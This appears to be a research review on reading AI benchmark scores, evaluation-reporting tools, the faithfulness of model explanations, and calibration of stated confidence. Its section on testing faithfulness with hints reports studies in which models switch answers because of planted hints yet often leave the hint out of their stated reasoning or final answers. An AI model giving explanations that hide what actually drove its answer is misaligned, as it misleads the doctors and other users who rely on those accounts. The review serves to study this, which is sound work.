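Kelly and colleagues used single questions without outside tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. A hospital's chatbot adds instructions, a search engine and filters, any of which can make the answers better or worse. The software firm also chooses settings such as reasoning effort. In the Standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 38.6% at medium. A firm could truthfully advertise a model's best published score while selling a product that never uses the setting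 that produced it.

The people using the product affect its results too. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and were no better than a control group who used their usual sources. Some of the people consulting the models left out important details, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answers.

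Those models are now old, and doctors would know better which details to provide. But although the 94.9% was a correct measurement of the models, anyone who used it to predict how much the public would benefit would have been badly misled. A hospital could find out how much a product would help by testing the finished version with the staff who will use it.

### Evaluation Cards

A buyer who wants to check these assumptions needs to know how someone obtained each score. That information is often missing, or scattered over model cards, leaderboards and company blogs that use incompatible formats. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built an online tool that gathers published results into standard records. They based its fields on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. (Jo and Wilson use the name "Evaluation Card" for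 something else, a form on which researchers explain their assumptions about ability.)

Each record replaces a simple statement such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with a path of five levels.

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
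| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the 99.4% comes from one part of one benchmark in the MATH family. It also stops readers from comparing two scores that share a label but cover different questions. If a medical benchmark had a split for kidney failure, the purchasing manager could look it up directly.

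The tool then adds four *signals*, which are automatic checks on the record behind a score.

| Signal | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings needed to repeat the test are on record | Ignores other influences, such as hardware |
| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry | Measures documentation, not the quality of the test |
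| Provenance | Who reported the score, and the benchmark's known risks | Relies on what reporters say about their ties to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether results for the same test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Ignores differences due to chance |

Readers can view the same record in two modes. *Research mode* lists the missing settings by name and explains the scoring in detail. *Summary mode*, the default, is for regulators and other non-technical readers. It replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and adds short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. All the policy specialists interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The interviewees generally liked the tool, but Reuel and colleagues have not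 yet tested whether it helps people make better decisions.

They also used the tool to audit public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's abstract lists 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body lists 101,955 and 12. The differences are too small to affect the findings.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The settings most often missing were maximum output length and *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Developers seem to report basic settings less often than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported on, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none.

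The tool takes many results from leaderboards, so a setting that a developer disclosed only in a technical report may count as missing. The finding on benchmark documentation needs more caution. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields, or about 3 of 28. But the tool draws much of this information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median may therefore reflect gaps in the collection as much as poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators.

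For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often not the model's developer. Results from the developer alone were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and of general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety tests (0.8%). But a single result, even from an outsider, gives readers nothing to check it against. The tool could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a change of setup can alter a score even when everyone reports honestly.

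### STREAM and Audit Cards

Two earlier proposals address parts of the same problem. One, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with those in chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard includes a three-page template.

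When a test measures dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring. If a developer measured a model's knowledge of pathogens with software that held it back, as the Standard setup apparently held back GPT-6 Astra, the model would look safer than it is. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. By contrast, for a hospital choosing a chatbot, the greater worry is usually a setup that makes the model look too good.

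Audit Cards, from Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), mainly record the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators were, what conflicts of interest they had, what they set out to test, how much access they had to the model, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important parts of this information. It is important for independent audits because an auditor who could only question a public chatbot may have missed problems that one with full access would find.

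Both proposals depend on someone filling in the details of each evaluation, so the reports can include explanations that software could not find in a table of scores, such as why a result justified releasing a model. Evaluation Cards contain less information about each test but cover thousands of models without needing developers to cooperate. A report that follows STREAM would be more useful to a regulator reviewing one model for biological risks, while Evaluation Cards would better suit a purchasing manager comparing ten products.

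### How scores affect people's trust

Scores change how people treat a model, at least until they have seen how it performs. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, published before chatbots were common, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked nearly 2,000 people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a simple model. They told participants how accurate the model had been on earlier data, and varied both this figure and how well the model performed during the task.

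Participants reported more trust in the model, and more often changed their predictions to match its predictions, when its stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank after they saw how well the model did. If they had seen it do badly, the stated accuracy made very little difference. This is encouraging, because a person's own experience is usually better evidence about her own cases than a published average. But these participants found out the right answers. A doctor who rarely finds out whether a chatbot was right has less evidence to weigh against the published number, so it may influence her for longer.

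Xu and colleagues instead asked whether physicians' opinions of language models match the models' benchmark scores. Six models and three human doctors analyzed nine cases, and each of 37 physicians compared and marked the analyses for some of the cases. The researchers rewrote the analyses in a uniform style and supplied reference answers. They combined the marks for seven qualities, such as accurate diagnosis and suitable treatment, into one score for how capable each model seemed.

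Models with higher benchmark scores seemed more capable to the physicians, but an extra point made less difference to their opinions of strong models than of weak ones. With only six models, the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. The physicians also disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case.

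The physicians in the study judged the analyses themselves, so the study did not test whether seeing a benchmark score changes a physician's trust. It is more relevant to a purchasing manager choosing between two models near the top of a leaderboard. Her doctors may hardly notice the difference between the models, and if she asks only one doctor to try both, another could easily give a different answer.

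## Explanations of a model's answers

Many AI products attach an explanation to each answer. "Explanation" can mean either an account of why the system produced the answer or an argument that the answer is right.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI tool examines a chest X-ray, finds a shadow and recommends a biopsy. The doctor might see any of these explanations.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
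| Feature importance | A map highlights the part of the X-ray that most raised the risk score |
| Counterfactual | With a smooth-edged shadow, the tool would not have recommended a biopsy |
| Similar cases | The most similar earlier X-ray for which the tool also recommended one |
| Stated reasons | "The shadow has an irregular edge and has grown since March" |
| Reasoning trace | Several pages in which the model considers an infection, compares measurements and changes its mind |
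| Summary of the trace | Three sentences giving the main steps |
| Cited sources | A link to a guideline on when to perform biopsies |

Feature importance, counterfactuals and similar cases became common with programs that return a label or a score. A simple way to measure a feature's importance is to hide it and see how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the program's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes when it is added to various combinations of other features. A list of important features may not show how they work together. In "no sign of cancer", for instance, the words "no" and "cancer" matter as a pair, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that score pairs and groups of words.

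Language models usually explain their answers in prose without being asked. A model may write its reasons before or after it reaches an answer, and a product can also have a second model write them. Companies don't always show users the reasoning trace itself. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

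### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful* explanation reflects what caused the output, while a *plausible* one sounds right to the reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an experiment by Palod and colleagues illustrates. DeepSeek R1 answered difficult science and maths questions. Some participants saw its reasoning trace, and others saw an argument for the answer written by a different model, which was given only the question and the answer and had no information about how R1 reached it. Participants said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for the trace.

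Users often assume that explanations are faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at its answers, particularly when it gave steps or sources. Three, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT produces text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

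How much faithfulness matters depends on the reader's purpose. A developer looking for racial bias in a credit model and an applicant contesting a refusal both need to know what influenced the model's scores. A doctor checking a drug dose may not, because if every step of the calculation shown is correct, the dose is correct, even if the model reached it some other way.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

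Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so they often introduce a cause themselves. In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model reads a post in which someone asks strangers online to judge their behavior, and decides whether the person was in the wrong. The researchers then ask again, adding that an expert thinks the person was not in the wrong. If the model changes its verdict to match, the expert's opinion probably influenced it, and a complete account of its reasons would mention the expert.

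In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that hints of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that generate long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

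1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges that it depended on the hint.

This left 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It was only weakly related to model size and also depended on the hint.

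| Hint | Share of cases acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second judging method, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% rather than 53.9%. Models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time but often presented the opinion as if it had not determined their answer.

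Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher comparison by keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but they may also omit it because answers are much shorter than traces.

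A doctor can give such a hint by accident. If she writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", she has told the chatbot which answer she expects. If it agrees and lists features of the scan, she may mistake this for an independent second opinion. A hint may also come from a document the chatbot looks up, such as a colleague's note in the patient's record. Gema and Rajani (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models hints about what the user would prefer to hear. All 15 were less likely to say they were tailoring the answer when the hint came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to say so when the hint was implicit.

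### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Any short account of a huge computation must leave things out, so an explanation can be incomplete but accurate about the causes it mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced each one with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the model had been using the text it wrote. They also had the models explain the same answer many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little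 difference with less conspicuous hints, such as marks beside the suggested answer.

The objection seems right about the word "unfaithful", and it matters to researchers who want to know whether reasoning traces carry any information about a model's decisions. It is less reassuring for users, because a doctor normally reads one explanation, not 16. If that explanation doesn't mention that her own suggestion influenced the answer, she can't allow for it.

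The hint test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without any hints, by looking for contradictions. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasons each time. The 2026 paper also tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help people or programs judge claims about why the model behaved as it did. None of the tools did better than reading the transcript.

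### Why an ideal reasoner would not need an explanation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would be useless to an ideal reasoner, according to a proof by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Let $X$ be all the information about a case, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two. Let $R$ be the score that a perfectly rational decision-maker can expect, if she knows exactly how all of these relate to the truth. Then

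$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Because $Z$ is computed from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, it cannot change how likely she thinks it is that the patient has the disease. Her best decision and her expected score therefore stay the same.

By the same reasoning, if she has all the information that the model had, she doesn't need its answer either. This argument makes the whole AI system redundant, so it isn't about ordinary doctors. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people fall short of the ideal.

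An explanation might address at least three ways in which people fall short of an ideal reasoner. A doctor may lack time to read a 200-page patient record, and an explanation could direct her to the one relevant line. She may have looked at an X-ray without noticing a shadow. She may also not know how the model works. If a map shows that the model reacted to a label in the corner of the image and not to the lung, she has a good reason to ignore its recommendation.

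The proof also doesn't apply to explanations that contain new information. If the tool cites a guideline the doctor has never read or an earlier scan she hasn't seen, she couldn't have worked out that information from the X-ray and the recommendation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend first calculating how much decisions could improve. In their example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and avoiding the biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital records, they estimate that an ideal reasoner with all the information about each patient would score about 0.12 more than one with none, an improvement of roughly a quarter. They also estimate what the ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. Similar cases and counterfactual examples were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all four provided only a small part of the possible gain. An explanation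 can therefore help much only if it leads the doctor to use the X-ray better, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

### Explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people

In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used a law school test, explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues tested whether the prose that language models write has the same effect.

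In one experiment, 308 American adults each saw eight factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, "Theta". Half of the answers were wrong. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. One question, for example, was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

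| Theta's answer came with | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, so they improved discrimination, people's ability to tell the two apart.

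Including the explanation may still be the better choice for some products. When Theta was right, people did 6.5 points better with both the explanation and sources than with sources alone, and when it was wrong, they did 8.7 points worse. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, showing both would produce more correct decisions once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. Many current chatbots do better than that on factual questions. Sources alone might still be safer where following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

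Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share only about half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions occurred by chance in particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

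When Theta supplied links, participants opened one only about 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The links didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which popular AI search products often gave inaccurate sources, which might well lead people away from the right answer.

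### Evidence on the same page

People check sources far more often when it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw reasons for each verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty about it, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. All participants could click to open two pieces of evidence on the same page.

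Only three people never opened any evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% in the group without explanations, but 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People apparently used explanations partly as a substitute for reading the evidence.

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
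| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. The experiment supports this only in part, because everyone had the evidence and there was no group without it for comparison. The study was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small increase in over-reliance.

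Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants who chose to do more research instead of using it didn't have to do the research. A busy doctor would have to, so they might accept more wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues did not name the sources of the evidence, so that participants' opinions of particular publications would not influence the experiment. Many participants objected, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several found evidence more credible if it contained statistics, although unreliable sources can include statistics as easily as reliable ones.

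### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In the experiments on sources and evidence, people could check the answers, but Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking very difficult. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

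There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each also saw one kind of explanation, which was R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
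| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did. People shown either one judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. (Other figures in the paper imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 55%, which is also negligible.) The difference between the two acceptance rates was as large for traces as for two-sided arguments. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that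 only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition in which this happened. The differences were smaller with summaries than with two-sided arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the groups that saw explanations. It was therefore lower even with traces and one-sided arguments, which the abstract says fail to inform.

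Traces and two-sided arguments differed most clearly in how often people accepted the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People accepted 64.5% of answers with traces and 57.3% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, and traces are better when rejecting a right answer is the worse mistake. If a model were right 90% of the time, people who behaved as in this experiment would judge about 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly.

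All these comparisons are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce the 7-point gap between two-sided arguments and no explanation. The effect of traces on the acceptance of right answers is larger but is still based on only 25 people.

The analysis also suggests how traces might have helped. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. R1's traces may have been more confused when its answers were wrong, and readers may have taken the confusion as a warning. If so, replacing a trace with a tidy summary would remove that warning.

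Readers don't necessarily like the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people assess solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a single planted error. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct solutions, and they trusted the solutions highly but were not very willing to check them.

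People who already agree with a model's answer may barely examine the reasoning behind it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with the answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. It also found that people who agreed more detected fewer errors.

### Experts who answer first

One way to make people think about a question is to have them answer it before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar techniques, which they call cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament that shows how experts behave under such a rule.

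Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose partners from 16 AI systems. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers and explanations of two AI partners, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while a randomly chosen AI partner was right 59.4% of the time. The AI partners misled teams into abandoning a right answer in only 1.7% of the relevant cases, and teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. But answering first did not protect teams when one AI partner agreed with their wrong answer, because they then failed to adopt the other partner's right answer in 64.5% of cases.

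Explanations seem to have played a minor part. Gor and colleagues watched recordings of the discussions and found that when teams revised their answers, they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35% and an explanation in only 4.4%.

The players also tended to choose explanations for the wrong reasons. Quotations and wording similar to the question's best predicted which explanations they chose, while a clear understanding of the question and coherent reasoning best predicted a right answer. Only reliance on specific evidence, such as a clue in the question, strongly predicted both. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited such clues.

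These are correlations, because the explanations were not randomly assigned. The ratings for understanding and coherence also came from a language model, which may have rated explanations higher when it identified the answer as correct.

In another part of the game, teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI partner answer on its own or to mute it. An explanation of an answer can't help with this decision, because the AI hasn't answered yet. The teams relied largely on the AI's recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their partners on, but only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment. People who let an AI agent work unsupervised face a similar decision, and they need to know its track record.

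### When explanations help

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either could alone, because they rarely let people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, and they found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easy enough.

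Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys. It could add a fluent paragraph about how damaged kidneys remove drugs more slowly, but that would be true even if the dose were wrong, and the doctor would still have to find a dosing table and do the calculation herself. If the chatbot instead showed the kidney test result it used, the formula and the relevant line of the dosing table, she could check the dose in half a minute. This explanation would help her even if it didn't describe how the model had reached its answer.

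Kim and colleagues' participants seldom followed links to other websites, while nearly all of Warren and colleagues' participants opened evidence on the same page. Leaving the page takes more effort, which probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks and instructions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When people can't check an answer, reasons against it may help, but only if they are more convincing for wrong answers than for right ones. In one of Palod and colleagues' problems, R1 correctly evaluated an integral. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, without any evidence that R1 had made them. Anyone could write a similar list about any calculation. Objections like this make readers more cautious about right and wrong answers alike, which may be why people accepted fewer right answers when they saw arguments on both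 sides than when they saw a reasoning trace.

A specific objection is more useful. In the question about Brazil, the reader needed only to notice that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Most participants missed or ignored this, and Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. Similarly, the doctor could be warned that the recommended dose assumes normal kidney function, while the patient's latest test shows otherwise. She could confirm this by looking at the test result.

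## Communicating uncertainty

A chatbot can also show the doctor how likely its answer is to be wrong, by giving a percentage, colouring the doubtful words or beginning with "I'm not sure, but". She can read this faster than an explanation. Whether it helps depends on how the chatbot produces the signal and what she can do in response.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a chatbot tells a doctor that a treatment has a 70% chance of working for her patient. Large trials may have shown that it works for seven in ten similar patients, or the trials may have included hardly anyone like her patient, so that 70% is a rough guess. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, which comes from randomness or noise in whatever the system is predicting. The second kind, *epistemic* uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge.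 More data of the same kind will reduce only epistemic uncertainty, but a different source of data, such as a more reliable test, may also reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a breast cancer tool's prediction for a young woman is uncertain because its training data included few young women, the doctor might ask a specialist. If the prediction is uncertain because the scan produces many false alarms, the doctor might order a better scan. If it is uncertain only because the disease is unpredictable, neither step will help much, and the doctor and patient have to decide under risk. The doctor can't tell from a single percentage which of these situations applies.

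A percentage in a language model's answer can be the probability that the answer is correct, or it can be part of the answer itself. For example, a chatbot may assign a 99% probability to the claim that a treatment works for 70% of patients. In research on language models, "confidence" usually means the first number, here 99%.

### Calibrated and useless

A system's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the person using the system.

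The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$. The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately. For an answer with confidence $p_i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

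$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Imagine three chatbots that give the same ten answers, seven of them right, but state different levels of confidence.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for six, 40% for four | 6 of 6, and 1 of 4 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
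| C | 98% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

For chatbot B, the gap is 10 points in the group of six and 15 points in the group of four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Its squared errors are 0.01 for each of the six right answers at 90%, 0.36 for the right answer at 40% and 0.16 for each of the three wrong ones. They total 0.90 over ten answers, so its Brier score is 0.09.

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Chatbot B is less well calibrated, but a doctor who checks only its four low-confidence answers will find all three mistakes. B has the better Brier score because the score improves when confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. However, a model can also improve its Brier score just by making fewer mistakes.

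A third metric, the AUC (area under the curve), measures only this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chatbots A and C have an AUC of 0.5, no better than random guessing, while B's is 0.93.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. This works less well for free text, because a correct statement can have many wordings. "Twice a day", "twice daily" and "every 12 hours" all describe the same dosing schedule, but the probability is split among them, so each can have a low probability even if the model gives no probability to any other schedule. A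 false statement can also have a high probability if it resembles text that was common in the training data.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning, regardless of wording. This takes several times as much compute, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares this method with token probabilities for models that answer questions about images. A measure based on token probabilities was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test when the models answered directly, but agreement was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. In one case, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities from 0.047 to 0.200. One likely reason is that a model that has just written an argument for an answer will assign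 that answer a high probability, even if the argument is wrong.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers don't release token probabilities, but the model generates the number as it does any other text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that chat models that didn't reason before answering gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

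Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. After this training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such training works less well when a model starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time, because it rarely tries other values. First teaching the model to use a wider range improved calibration and made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks.

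Developers can train a separate program on records of past errors to predict new ones. If suitable records exist, the program can predict exactly what the user wants to know, such as whether a programmer will have to change a line of code.

### How well current models do

Stated confidence has become more informative as models have improved. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, since a model that is always 20 points too confident would have a perfect correlation. Models were also more overconfident on harder questions, where users most need a warning.

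*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from Google's previous generation. On questions nobody could know the answer to, strong models were underconfident. They stated 25% confidence, the lowest level available, but guessed correctly far more often than that.

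More capable models are not always better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy on logical proofs but an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time but had an ECE of 0.13, close to GPT-5.2's 0.12.

The September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier material and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% for its 123 answers to the easier material, but only 82.9% were right. It made about 21 mistakes, while its stated confidence implied about two.

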